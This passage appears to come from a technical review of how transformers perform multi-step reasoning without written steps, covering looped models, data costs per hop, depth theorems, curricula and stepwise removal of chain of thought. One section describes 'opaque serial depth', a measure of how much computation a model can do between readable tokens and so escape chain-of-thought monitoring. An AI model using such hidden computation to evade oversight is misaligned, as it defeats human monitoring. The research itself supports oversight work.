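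The researchers found signs of the same shortcut in pretrained language models fine-tuned on single facts. They removed the first relation from two-hop questions, so a question about the birthplace of a novel's author became one about the novel's birthplace. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the original answer even for these shortened questions, though only slightly when the model still got the full question wrong. The evidence that identity examples improve accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they teach two-step reasoning, and Lin, Chen and Xu did not test them on a network like the one in which Wang and colleagues found the failure.

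### Using the same layers twice

The other repairs change the architecture so that both lookups can use the same stored facts. Wang and colleagues gave layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4. With φ at 12.6, the model learned to answer questions that chain two set-aside facts, though it learned these much more slowly than questions about familiar facts.

A looped transformer generalizes this idea by running one block of layers several times. For "Orla, teacher, landlord", the first pass can find Benk. In the second pass, the same weights that complete "Benk, landlord" can retrieve Tamsin, so the model needs only one copy of each fact. However, the first pass must leave Benk in a form that the block can use as input. The identity examples encourage a similar match between input and output, and learning this match may be partly why success comes so late.

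In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues tested looped models with the same numbers of single, set-aside and two-hop facts as in the main run of Wang and colleagues. They trained separate models that ran a four-layer block one, two, four or eight times. The model that ran the block once, an ordinary 4-layer transformer, failed completely on the set-aside facts. The model that ran it twice learned to chain them after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and the model that ran it four times took about 2,000. The four-run model also needed less computing time than the two-run model, even though each training step took longer.

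An ordinary 8-layer transformer does as much computation per question as the 2-pass model but never scored above zero on these questions, so the extra computation alone can't explain the looped model's success. The looped models learned in three stages, and began to chain set-aside facts only after reaching near-perfect accuracy on new questions about familiar facts.

The ordinary model may also fail because it finds the bridge entity too late, but this can't be the main cause. Kohli and colleagues found that on questions about set-aside facts, the bridge entity became readable only from layer 7 onward, which leaves almost no layers for the second lookup. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, however, the model also failed on questions with a familiar first fact and an unfamiliar second one, even though it found the bridge entity in time.

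Looping lets a model reuse a fact, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so immediately. For example, the looped models of He and colleagues failed to use newly taught facts as second hops. Both passes used the same weights, so the failure may have occurred because the new facts were stored in a form that worked only with the original input words.

### How many hops a looped model can follow

A looped model can run more passes after training than it did during training. To test whether this lets it answer questions with more hops, Kohli and colleagues used a smaller network of 200 entities and 10 relations. They trained each model on single facts and two-hop questions, then added longer questions one hop at a time whenever accuracy on new questions reached 95%. These tests use longer chains of familiar facts, not set-aside facts.

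The researchers' first models, trained on up to 40 hops, still did well at 80, but they had learned a shortcut. When the researchers patched hidden states on 60-hop questions, they found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. In a random network, two people can have the same landlord, so chains from different starting points merge, and after many steps the last few relations almost determine the answer. The researchers then rebuilt the network so that no relation linked two entities to the same one. Chains from different starting points could no longer merge, so the model had to use the whole chain.

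On the new network, models with more training passes generally learned longer chains:

| Passes in training | Longest chain learned | Longest chain with extra passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |

The 8-pass model handled 16 hops using 32 layer applications (eight passes through four layers), an average of two per hop. Without extra passes, none of the models did well on chains longer than those they had learned. Extra passes helped only models trained with more than four passes.

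The 8-pass model's advantage came partly from training on longer chains. When Kohli and colleagues limited all training to 12 hops, the 6-pass model reached 14 hops and the 8-pass model reached 19. A model whose number of training passes varied randomly between two and eight also reached 19. Under the original training schedule, this variable model learned longer chains than the fixed 8-pass model. It needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn questions of up to four hops, but relatively few more to reach 19 hops. This suggests that most of the difficulty is in finding a reusable lookup. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models with the same number of layer applications, and could not go beyond the lengths they had learned.

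*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) studied looping with links given in the input instead of stored in the weights. The model reads a network of nodes and decides whether a path leads from one node to another. Attention can move information only between linked nodes, so each pass of the single-layer block carries it across at most one link. After training on paths of one to five links, the model solved paths of up to eight when it had at least one pass per link. With one pass too few, its accuracy dropped to chance. An ordinary transformer scored 77% at six links and fell to chance at eight.

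The number of links the looped model could follow depended on its width. With 128 numbers in each hidden state, it fell to chance at 10 links however many passes it ran, but with 256 it scored 84%. These results show that a repeated operation can carry information further than it did in training. They provide little evidence about whether a model can find the operation on its own, because the restriction on attention already forces it to follow the links.

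Chen removed that restriction in a task with shuffled sentences about family relations, and the gains were much smaller. After training on chains of up to five relations, accuracy was at least 66% on chains of six and seven and approached chance at nine. More passes helped up to a point. On five-relation chains, accuracy rose from 69.8% with one pass to 81.7% with 12.

### When extra passes hurt

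Kohli and colleagues found that too many passes eventually made the answers worse, an effect called overthinking. They measured the difference between the logit of the correct answer and that of its strongest competitor. This margin rose with each pass, peaked and then fell, on both easy and hard questions. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline was enough to make the answer wrong. The model trained with a variable number of passes stopped improving on long chains after 15 passes, although its margin fell more slowly than those of the other models.

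Stopping at the right time avoids some of the damage. An earlier method stops when another pass barely changes the output probabilities, but it often stopped these models too early, while the probabilities were still spread over several answers. Kohli and colleagues also required the probabilities to be concentrated on few enough answers. With both conditions, the models used more passes on longer chains and performed better overall.

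Chen saw little overthinking, even at 20 passes on the path task and 24 on a task with nested true-or-false expressions. One likely reason is a gate that initially keeps about 88% of the previous state at each pass, which makes it easier to preserve an answer the model has already found. But the tasks required only a choice between two answers, and the tests stopped at 24 passes, so the contrast with Kohli and colleagues' results doesn't show that the gate prevents overthinking in general.

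Scoring the model's answer after every pass during training made it less accurate on long paths. It scored 65 to 69% on 12-link paths after a single pass, although one pass can't carry information that far, so it had probably learned to guess from clues such as how many links the starting node has. With 256 numbers per hidden state, its accuracy on 10-link paths was about 50%, compared with 84% when training scored only the final answer.

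## What longer chains cost in data and layers

The looped models of Kohli and colleagues learned chains of up to 16 hops by training on each new length only after mastering the one before. An ordinary transformer can learn three-hop and four-hop questions without training on shorter ones, but each extra hop takes several times as many training questions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured this increase and examined how the trained models work through a chain.

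### How much data each extra hop takes

Yao and colleagues invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", and divided the people into five groups of 100. Each relation leads from a person in one group to a randomly chosen person in the next. Every question starts in the first group, so a four-hop question ends in the fifth. The training text contained all 10,000 facts and a random sample of questions with the same number of hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test used new questions about the same facts. The model was a 12-layer GPT-2 with random starting weights and rotary position embeddings.

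Half of the possible two-hop questions were enough for near-perfect accuracy. The same number of three-hop or four-hop questions left the model at 2 or 3%, where guessing among the 100 possible answers would give 1%. The percentages in brackets are accuracy on new questions:

| Hops | Possible questions | Largest training set that was too small | Smallest training set that was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
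| 2 | 40,000 | none tested | 20,000 (99.9%) |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 (4.9%) | 200,000 (94.6%) |
| 4 | 16 million | 1 million (6.3%) | 2 million (100%) |

Three hops therefore took 10 times as much data as two hops, and four hops took 100 times as much. In a smaller network of 250 people and 10 relations, they took 5 and 20 times as much. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, needed the same amounts of data on the smaller network. Starting from a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text did not reduce the amounts either.

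Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. They tested only three chain lengths, too few to establish an exponential law, and the thresholds are rough because the training sets differed in size by factors of two or more. The requirement grew more slowly than the number of possible questions. As chains lengthened, the share of possible questions needed to train the larger network fell from at most a half to between an eighth and a quarter, then to between a sixteenth and an eighth.

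The amount of data needed also depends on how long training lasts. Most runs lasted 20,000 steps, and the four-hop runs on the larger network lasted 40,000. The two-hop model of Wang and colleagues needed about 700,000 steps to generalize, so some of the models that failed here might have succeeded with much longer training. More data made training faster here too. With 400,000 three-hop questions, the model reached 100% by step 5,000, when the model with 200,000 was at about 10%.

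### More facts or more combinations

Each extra hop adds one fact to a question and multiplies the number of possible relation sequences by 20. From each starting person there are 20ᵏ sequences of k relations, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. To find out which of these changes makes long chains require more training data, Yao and colleagues kept the questions at four hops and limited which relations could appear in the first two positions, while still allowing any of the 20 in the last two.

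When all questions began with the same two relations, the model learned the four-hop task from 20,000 questions, which had also been enough for two hops. The number of questions it needed rose rapidly as the researchers allowed more relations in those positions. They conclude that the data requirement depends mainly on the number of relation combinations and much less on the number of facts in a chain.

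The test supports the claim about combinations better than the claim about facts. If every question begins with "the teacher of the instructor", a model can learn the result of those two hops as a single fact about each of the 100 starting people. It then has fewer lookups to do, as well as fewer combinations to learn. A cleaner test would keep the number of combinations fixed while preventing the model from merging hops.

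### One lookup after another

In the four-hop model that Yao and colleagues trained on two million questions, linear probes could identify all three bridge entities and the answer at the last token before the answer, but did poorly at every earlier token. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model found the bridge entity earlier, at the first relation. Word order probably explains the difference. In Yao and colleagues' questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name, so the model can't look up anyone until it reaches the end of the question.

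To test whether the model used these entities, the researchers replaced the state at the last token with the state from another question. For the first hop, they chose a question with a different first bridge entity but the same people at the second, third and fourth hops. As in the equation experiment that kept an intermediate value the same, the swap should matter only until the model has done its second lookup, because both questions have then reached the same person.

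Swapping the first entity had its largest effect in layer 1 and little effect in later layers. Swapping the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and swapping entities further along the chain mattered in even later layers. The model therefore seems to look up one person after another as it moves through the layers.

Models with fewer layers had trouble with longer chains, as this account would predict. Yao and colleagues trained them on the smaller network, with enough data for a 12-layer model to succeed at each length. The scores are percentages:

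| Question length | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 hops | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 hops | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Reaching 90% took about one more layer for each extra hop. The range of two to four hops is too short to show whether the number of layers would keep growing at this rate.

### The depth theorem

Yao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of layers. Suppose a transformer has L layers, H attention heads per layer and d numbers in each hidden state, and stores each number with p bits. If it answers every k-hop question correctly, then for some sets of relations

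L ≥ k / (8pdH).

For a model of fixed width, precision and number of heads, the minimum number of layers therefore grows in proportion to k. The theorem assumes that attention is limited to earlier tokens, that there are at least k + 2 entities, and that the starting entity doesn't affect the attention pattern, although the relations may.

The proof counts how much information can reach the end of the question:

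1. The relations come before the starting entity, so the states at the relation tokens can't depend on that entity.
2. Only the last four tokens, from the entity to the end of "Answer:", can combine the entity with the relations. If attention doesn't depend on the entity, each head in each layer brings each of these tokens one fixed vector of pd bits from the earlier text. The total is 4LpdH bits.
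3. These bits must be enough to answer the question for every possible starting entity. They must therefore identify the combined effect of all k relations.
4. Yao and colleagues construct two relations that can produce at least (3/2)ᵏ different combined effects. Distinguishing them takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH must be larger than k/2.

The theorem's lower bound on layers is far too low to explain why the paper's own models needed four or five. With the width and number of attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 and 16 bits per number, the bound reaches one layer only when the chain has about 1.2 million hops. The theorem shows how the required number of layers grows in the worst case, while the evidence about chains of two to four hops comes from the patching and the smaller models.

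It is also unknown whether the assumption about attention is necessary. Yao and colleagues see no obvious way that entity-dependent attention could make the task easier, but they have no proof that it can't. They cite another depth theorem that doesn't need the assumption, but it applies to a harder task in which every function takes a second input.

### Why some chains need fewer layers

The theorem is consistent with the proof by Liu and colleagues that a logarithmic or even a fixed number of layers can be enough for a chain. Combining neighbouring steps saves layers when a combined step is easy to describe, as with the 46 possible steps in arithmetic modulo 23.

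Relations between people don't reduce in this way. "The landlord of the teacher of" can lead each person to a different landlord, so the combined relation needs a table with an entry for every starting person. For 100 people with 100 possible answers each, the table takes about 664 bits. In the theorem, the number of entities has to grow with k, so the tables can eventually become too large for a hidden state of fixed width. If the width could grow with the chain, the theorem would no longer require more layers.

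In the shuffled lists of Tian and colleagues, by contrast, the chains are in the input, and the length a model can follow grows exponentially with the number of layers. Each token leads to only one other, so a partial chain is just a starting token and an end token, and the model can join two partial chains without a large table.

A fixed number of layers may not be enough even when every combined step is easy to describe. Yao and colleagues give the example of relations that rearrange five entities according to the group A5. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow chains of these relations at every length. The conjecture doesn't imply that the number of layers must grow linearly with chain length, so it is compatible with a method that needs only logarithmic growth.

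### An upper limit on unwritten computation

The theorem gives a lower limit for a particular task, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits for the Gemma 3 models. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation between one readable point, normally a token, and the next. They developed it to assess whether people can monitor an AI system by reading its chain of thought, since any longer computation has to pass through written steps.

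The limit is the length of the longest path through the network when it is broken into elementary operations with one or two inputs. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 10 steps, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the limit is 4,370 + 8 log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Even at the maximum length of about 33,000 tokens, the text adds only 120 steps.

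Other designs have much higher limits. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from one token to the next, the limit grows in proportion to the text's length. Some experimental models replace written steps with hidden states that they feed back into the first layer. If people can't interpret those states, each one adds the depth of another full pass to the limit. A memory that carries unreadable states from one query to the next removes the limit.

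### Easier questions, mixed in or taught first

Yao and colleagues tried two ways of using shorter questions to reduce the data requirement. In mixed training, the model saw questions of every length from the start. In curriculum training, it began with two-hop questions, and the researchers added three-hop and then four-hop questions. Both methods used the same shorter questions and the same total number of training steps. The test excluded longer questions that contained a shorter training question, so that the model could not reuse a memorized answer.

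The table gives the smallest tested multiple of the two-hop data that brought accuracy above 80%:

| Training | 3 hops, larger network | 4 hops, larger network | 3 hops, smaller network | 4 hops, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target length only | 10 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Mixed | 10 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Curriculum | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Mixing helped on the smaller network but did not lower the threshold on the larger one. The curriculum lowered it on both, and cut the larger network's four-hop threshold from two million questions to 100,000. These figures exclude the shorter questions, which numbered 132,000 for that task. Including them makes the reduction about ninefold instead of twentyfold.

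Patching during training suggests why the order matters. When the model trained only on four-hop questions, the effects of the first three bridge entities all appeared at about step 17,000. Under the curriculum, the model began to use the first bridge entity while learning two-hop questions, and later stages added the others in deeper layers. It could therefore learn a new lookup by extending a method that already worked, although the patching doesn't prove this caused the saving.

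### A curriculum for pretrained language models

In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) used much longer chains and models already trained on ordinary text. Each problem gives a starting fact, a goal and a set of rules such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", with invented words in place of "cat" and "mammal". The model must immediately name the next step in a proof of the goal. This is difficult because some rules lead to dead ends. The researchers measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search from the starting fact needed to identify the right branch.

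In each stage of the curriculum, the lookahead varied from one to a maximum. When the model reached 98% accuracy, the researchers raised the maximum by a fixed amount, the step size. They also increased the number of invented words, which helped the model progress faster than raising the lookahead alone. The comparison model trained on the full range of difficulties from the start, so it also saw easy problems. The experiment therefore tests whether ordering the problems by difficulty helps beyond including easy ones.

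With a curriculum step size of 8, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, reached 98% accuracy on problems with a lookahead of up to 256. Mixed training on the full range levelled off at about 45%. Much of that may have been guesswork, because the longest problems have only two branches and a random choice would be right about half the time. With a maximum lookahead of 128, mixed training eventually reached 98%, but it used 2.27 times as much compute as the curriculum.

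Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so it can't have followed 256 links at one per layer. A method that combines links could handle that many, but the experiments measure accuracy and don't show which method the model learned.

The step size had to be neither too large nor too small. These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B within about the same computing budget, with a target of 256:

| Step size | Lookahead reached | Outcome |
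|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | still progressing |
| 4 | 212 | still progressing |
| 8 | 256 | reached the target |
| 16 | 256 | reached the target |
| 32 | 192 | stalled |
| 64 | 128 | stalled |

Progress also slowed as the lookahead grew. Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 75, but the last five steps used about 42% of its compute. Huang and colleagues fitted each model's progress with a curve that levels off, and estimated ceilings of 51, 82 and 235 for Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Qwen3-0.6B had an estimated ceiling of 324 despite being smaller than two of these, so size isn't the only factor. Starting it from random weights lowered the estimate to about 120.

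The evidence for a ceiling is stronger for Pythia-1.4B than for Qwen3-0.6B. A curve fitted to the first 70% of each model's stages predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.7 steps of lookahead for Pythia-1.4B and 17 for Qwen3-0.6B. All the estimates come from training with a step size of 1, which was not the best choice for Qwen3-0.6B. The estimated ceilings are specific to this training procedure, and another procedure might take the same networks further.

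To test whether the skill carried over to other problems, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B up to a lookahead of 48 and ran it on 14 reasoning benchmarks. It scored higher than the mixed-training model on 11, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. The largest gain was on a version of ProofWriter, a test of deduction from written rules, where it scored 54.9% compared with 40.6%. But as the curriculum progressed, its score on this test went from 41.1% to 33.6%, then 39.3%, then 54.9%. Because each method had only one training run, swings this large leave the curriculum's benefit uncertain. The curriculum model scored slightly lower on NLGraph, whose graph problems might seem close to the training task.

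### When training never includes shorter chains

A model can fail on a long chain because its network can't represent a suitable method, because training doesn't find one, or because the model can't carry the method through enough steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tried to separate these causes with star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The input lists the links in random order and names the node at the end of one branch. The model must give the first node on that branch, which it can find by tracing the branch back from its end.

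Each model trained on graphs of a single length and received only the right answer. A model that traces only part of the branch still can't tell which first node is correct, so partial progress does nothing to improve its answers. The researchers started with branches of three nodes and lengthened them until the model no longer beat guessing for any number of branches:

| Model | Training graphs | Longest branch with above-chance accuracy |
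|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, from random weights | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |

Increasing the small transformer to 32 layers did not get it past three steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, did better than chance at up to seven steps when the prompt included solved examples.

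Some models could carry out more steps than they could learn directly. After training on five-step graphs, Qwen3-32B still beat guessing at eight steps, although language models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did. Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the limit for a learned method, but they also say that GPT-4o, trained on five steps, beat guessing at four steps more, which would make nine. Accuracy fell with each added step. Many wrong answers named a node further along the correct branch, as if the model had started tracing back from the end and stopped too soon.

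At six to eight steps, Qwen3-32B struggled mainly to find a method, since it could partly carry out one it had learned on shorter graphs. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models can handle much longer chains when training includes shorter problems, though that study used a different task and amount of training.

The exact ceiling of five is less certain. At that length, Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four or five branches but scored at chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o failed only with four branches. This irregular pattern suggests that luck in individual training runs affected which tasks the models learned. The largest models also trained on the fewest graphs. Xu and colleagues argue that more data would probably not help, partly because accuracy dropped abruptly from one length to the next. But Yao and colleagues' four-hop models improved from 6.3% to 100% when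 their training data doubled, so an abrupt failure can also result from too little data.

### Extra layers and supervision of the steps

Training can also give a model information about intermediate steps that it won't write out when it answers. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports that an auxiliary training loss let models solve at least five times as many unwritten steps as training on answers alone.

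Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, studied how such supervision interacts with the number of layers. Their problems contain facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C", and the model must decide whether a given statement follows. A problem's depth is how many rounds of applying the rules it takes to reach the statement or, if the statement doesn't follow, to run out of new conclusions. The training problems went up to depth 6.

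The model was trained both to answer directly and to write out a proof. An attention mask prevented the direct answer from using the written proof, but the two tasks shared the same layers. In 8-layer models, adding the proof task raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 18.9 percentage points on problems up to depth 6 from a different generator. The full benefit required at least as many layers as the depth of the problem.

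In the original problems, statements that appeared more often were more likely to be provable. Vompa and Tammet made clues like this much less useful by adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. The added pairs improved direct answers by 7.1 points when models also trained on proofs, but made no clear difference when they didn't. They suggest that removing a shortcut can leave a model unable to learn anything from the answers alone.

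Increasing the number of layers from 8 to 128 closed the gap between direct answers and written proofs on problems up to depth 6. Vompa and Tammet credit the added proof-training objective with making such deep models trainable, so their main scaling result doesn't show how much extra layers would help on their own. Closing the gap also took far more than one layer per round of deduction. On problems deeper than those in training, the models still did better when they wrote out the proof.

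## Removing the written steps gradually during training

Vompa and Tammet trained their models on written proofs and direct answers side by side. Implicit chain of thought also uses written steps, but removes them before training ends. Researchers first did this through distillation, which copies hidden states, and later by deleting the steps gradually.

### Copying the hidden states of a model that writes its steps

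Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, tried to turn a calculation that runs across written tokens into one that runs up through the layers. They did this in four stages:

1. A teacher model learns to solve problems with written working. As it writes, its hidden states form a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. The researchers keep one state per layer along the diagonal, from the bottom layer at the first token to the top layer at the last.
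2. A student model with the same number of layers receives these states in place of its own and learns to produce the answer from them.
3. An emulator model sees only the question and learns to predict the teacher's diagonal states.
4. The researchers feed the emulator's predictions to the student and train the two together on questions and answers alone.

With the diagonal, the emulator's task gets harder layer by layer, since its bottom layer predicts a state from the start of the written steps and its top layer predicts one from the end. On four-digit multiplication, using diagonal states gave 100% validation accuracy, compared with 84% for states from the teacher's top layer and 58% for states from its bottom layer. States from the first column, which come before all the written steps, gave only 30%. GPT-2 Small scores about the same with no-CoT training, so the benefit evidently came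 from the teacher's written steps.

The joint training at the end raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 9% to 22%. Before this training, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions back into equations much like the teacher's, but afterwards the translations were strings of unrelated words. This suggests that the system no longer followed the teacher's steps.

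GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, reached 97% accuracy on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit. GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers, reached 96% on both. Deng and colleagues suggested that the smaller model had too few layers for the longer calculation. The finished system uses more computation than one model of either size, because it contains both an emulator and a student. It ran at about 70% of the speed of a single model that answers directly.

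### Deleting the working one token at a time

In their 2024 paper, Deng and colleagues dropped the teacher and the emulator. Their method, stepwise internalization, starts with a model that has learned to write out its intermediate steps and removes more of them as training continues.

Let x be the question, z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the working and y the answer. Training first minimizes

−log P(y, z₁ … zₘ | x),

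which is small when the model gives a high probability to every token of the working and the answer. Once the researchers have deleted s tokens from the left, training minimizes

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁ … zₘ | x).

The number of deleted tokens follows the schedule

s(t) = ⌊Δt / T⌋,

where t counts training steps, T is the number of steps in one pass through the data, Δ is the number of tokens to delete per pass, and the brackets mean rounding down. For multiplication, Δ is 8. With 808,000 examples in batches of 32, one token disappears about every 3,200 steps.

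For 12 × 34 = 408, with all digits reversed, the question is 2 1 × 4 3 and the stages are:

| Stage | Working left in the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the model has to begin with the tens digit of 48 and supply the missing 8 when it adds up the columns. By stage 2, all of 48 is gone. The model still writes 360, but to find the tens digit of the answer it has to add the 6 to the unwritten 4, write 0 and carry 1. The later stages remove 360 in the same way. Each stage therefore adds only a little unwritten work.

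Even so, each token deletion disturbs training, so Deng and colleagues added two remedies. The optimizer adjusts each weight by an amount that depends on running averages of past gradients. A deletion changes the loss abruptly and makes these averages misleading, so one remedy is to reset them after each deletion.

The other remedy, removal smoothing, gives the model some practice at the stages ahead. It deletes s(t) + o tokens instead of s(t), where o is a random whole number with

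P(o) ∝ exp(−λo).

With λ = 4, each additional increase of one in o, the number of extra tokens removed, is about 55 times less likely than the last. In 98% of cases o is zero, and in the other 2% training removes at least one more token than the schedule requires.

### Results on multiplication

These are GPT-2 Small's scores, counting an answer as correct only if every digit is right:

| Digits in each number | Explicit chain of thought | No-CoT training | Distillation | Stepwise internalization |
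|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.95 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.99 |

On nine-digit numbers, the stepwise model was about 11 times as fast as the model that wrote its steps. The stepwise model succeeded on five-digit numbers with the same 12 layers, so a lack of layers cannot explain why distillation failed on them.

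Using larger models did not fix the poor results of training without chain of thought. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.76 on four-digit problems, while GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, scored only 0.34. On five-digit problems, neither scored above 0.02 after 40 passes through the training data.

On 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed some of the written steps. A version that Deng and colleagues saved at an earlier stage kept its accuracy above 0.7 and ran four times as fast as the model that wrote out every step. Removing only some of the steps can therefore be useful even when a model cannot do without them all.

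### A smaller gain on school mathematics

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems. For training, the researchers used about 378,000 similar problems generated with GPT-4.

| Model | Explicit chain of thought | No-CoT training | Distillation | Stepwise internalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | – | 0.31 |
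| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.38 | – | 0.51 |

Deng and colleagues emphasize that Mistral 7B outscored GPT-4 without written steps, 0.51 to 0.44. But Mistral had been fine-tuned on this kind of problem, while GPT-4 had only five examples in its prompt, so the no-CoT column is a fairer comparison.

By that comparison, GPT-2 Small kept about 60% of the advantage of explicit steps, Mistral 7B a little over 40% and Phi-3 about 7%. In multiplication, GPT-2 Small kept almost all of it, probably in part because long multiplication follows the same plan for every pair of numbers, whereas in a word problem the model has to work out which operations to perform. The Mistral model that Yu probed had been trained this way, and its accuracy collapsed when Yu reversed the order of the premises, so its unwritten method was evidently much less flexible than written working.

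### Ablations and training cost

Deng and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time on seven-digit multiplication, which has 148 tokens of working. Even with the full method, accuracy fell to zero at one point before recovering. The altered versions never fully recovered from such drops:

- Without removal smoothing, accuracy fell to zero after about 50 deletions and stayed there.
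- Without the optimizer reset, the same happened after about 100 deletions.
- Deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of 8 prevented the model from learning the task.
- Deleting from the right instead of the left did much worse.

Two other changes made little difference. Keeping the answer's original position numbers after each deletion made training steadier without improving the result. With the working rearranged to add partial products in pairs, the model scored 0.95 on nine-digit numbers but failed on 11-digit ones.

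These comparisons would be more convincing with several runs of each version. Deng and colleagues show two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed. One model solved the task after all the written steps were removed, and the other did not. A single failed run without smoothing could therefore be due to chance.

Longer working takes more training to remove, since the schedule deletes eight tokens per pass. Nine-digit multiplication needs about 31 passes, or 25 million example presentations, just to delete all 246 tokens. The token counts that Deng and colleagues report for four, five, seven and nine digits all equal 3N² + N − 6, where N is the number of digits, so the working grows quadratically, not exponentially as they write. For 11 digits the formula gives 368 tokens, which would still take a lot of training to delete, at 46 passes.

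### Success, failure and unusual inputs

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer models to add numbers modulo n, for example 25 numbers modulo 7, with the running totals as the written steps. They also tested sequences of rearrangements of three objects. They repeated each main experiment with 30 random seeds and counted a run as successful if the model scored above 95% on new problems.

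Training without chain of thought failed on these tasks, training with written steps worked, and gradually deleting the steps during training often worked. Each run with deletion either solved the task or did no better than guessing, much like the two nine-digit runs. Average accuracy would hide this, because 50% could mean that half the runs were perfect and half had learned nothing.

The researchers also tested the models on numbers drawn differently, so that the totals differed from those in training. Models that wrote their steps did about as well as before, but many that had learned to answer directly did badly, even when they had been nearly perfect on familiar inputs. In two runs that the researchers followed closely, accuracy on the unusual inputs fell progressively as they deleted more tokens. A shallow model that answers directly probably has to reduce a large sum modulo n all at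 once, and uniform random inputs include few extreme sums for it to learn from, whereas a model that writes each total adds only two numbers at a time. Liu and colleagues saw a similar weakness in models that counted 1s.

Tsilivis and colleagues also questioned whether the deletions need to be gradual. They trained models on a mix of examples with anywhere from none to all of the written steps, plus a hint about response length. Many of these models learned to answer directly without any deletion schedule. The same model could also write out all its steps when given the hint for a full-length response, and it then handled unusual inputs better. Training on partly deleted steps may therefore be what matters, regardless of order. Deng and colleagues' removal smoothing already mixes stages slightly. However, the mixture result comes from running totals, not multiplication.

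### How 12 layers can replace 246 tokens

Long multiplication of two nine-digit numbers has fewer dependent steps than the 246 tokens the training format uses to write it out. A 12-layer model could not carry out 246 dependent steps at one per layer. The format writes nine partial products, with running totals in brackets. Place-holding zeros, plus signs and brackets account for 58 of the tokens, and another 90 are digits of the partial products, which don't depend on one another. Only the remaining 98 tokens, the running totals, form a chain, and a model can avoid most of it by adding each column directly.

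The model can also spread the work across many positions. The question takes 19 tokens, so 12 layers produce 228 hidden states before the model writes any of the answer. In 2 1 × 4 3, the positions of the 4 and the 3 can both attend to the whole first number, so one could compute 12 × 4 while the other computes 12 × 30. Because each answer digit gets its own forward pass, the model doesn't have to finish every carry before it writes the units digit.

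Deng and colleagues give this as an advantage over distillation, which forces all the intermediate work into the single column of states at the end of the question. This may also explain why deletion from the right did badly. The last tokens of the working depend on the earlier ones, so when the last tokens are deleted first, the model has to compute them in the few positions between the remaining tokens and the answer. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a model trained with implicit chain of thought and found that it had learned the links between distant digits that models do not learn with standard training.

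Tsilivis and colleagues tested more directly whether unwritten steps need layers. They compared networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers with about the same number of parameters, so the shallower ones were wider. On 25 additions modulo 7, the wider, shallower networks succeeded more often, and the 25-layer networks did poorly although they had a layer for every step. On some tasks a single layer was enough. However, running totals are especially easy to compute with few layers because a model can add all the numbers at once. A model can't combine chained facts this way, and Yao and colleagues found that longer chains needed more layers.

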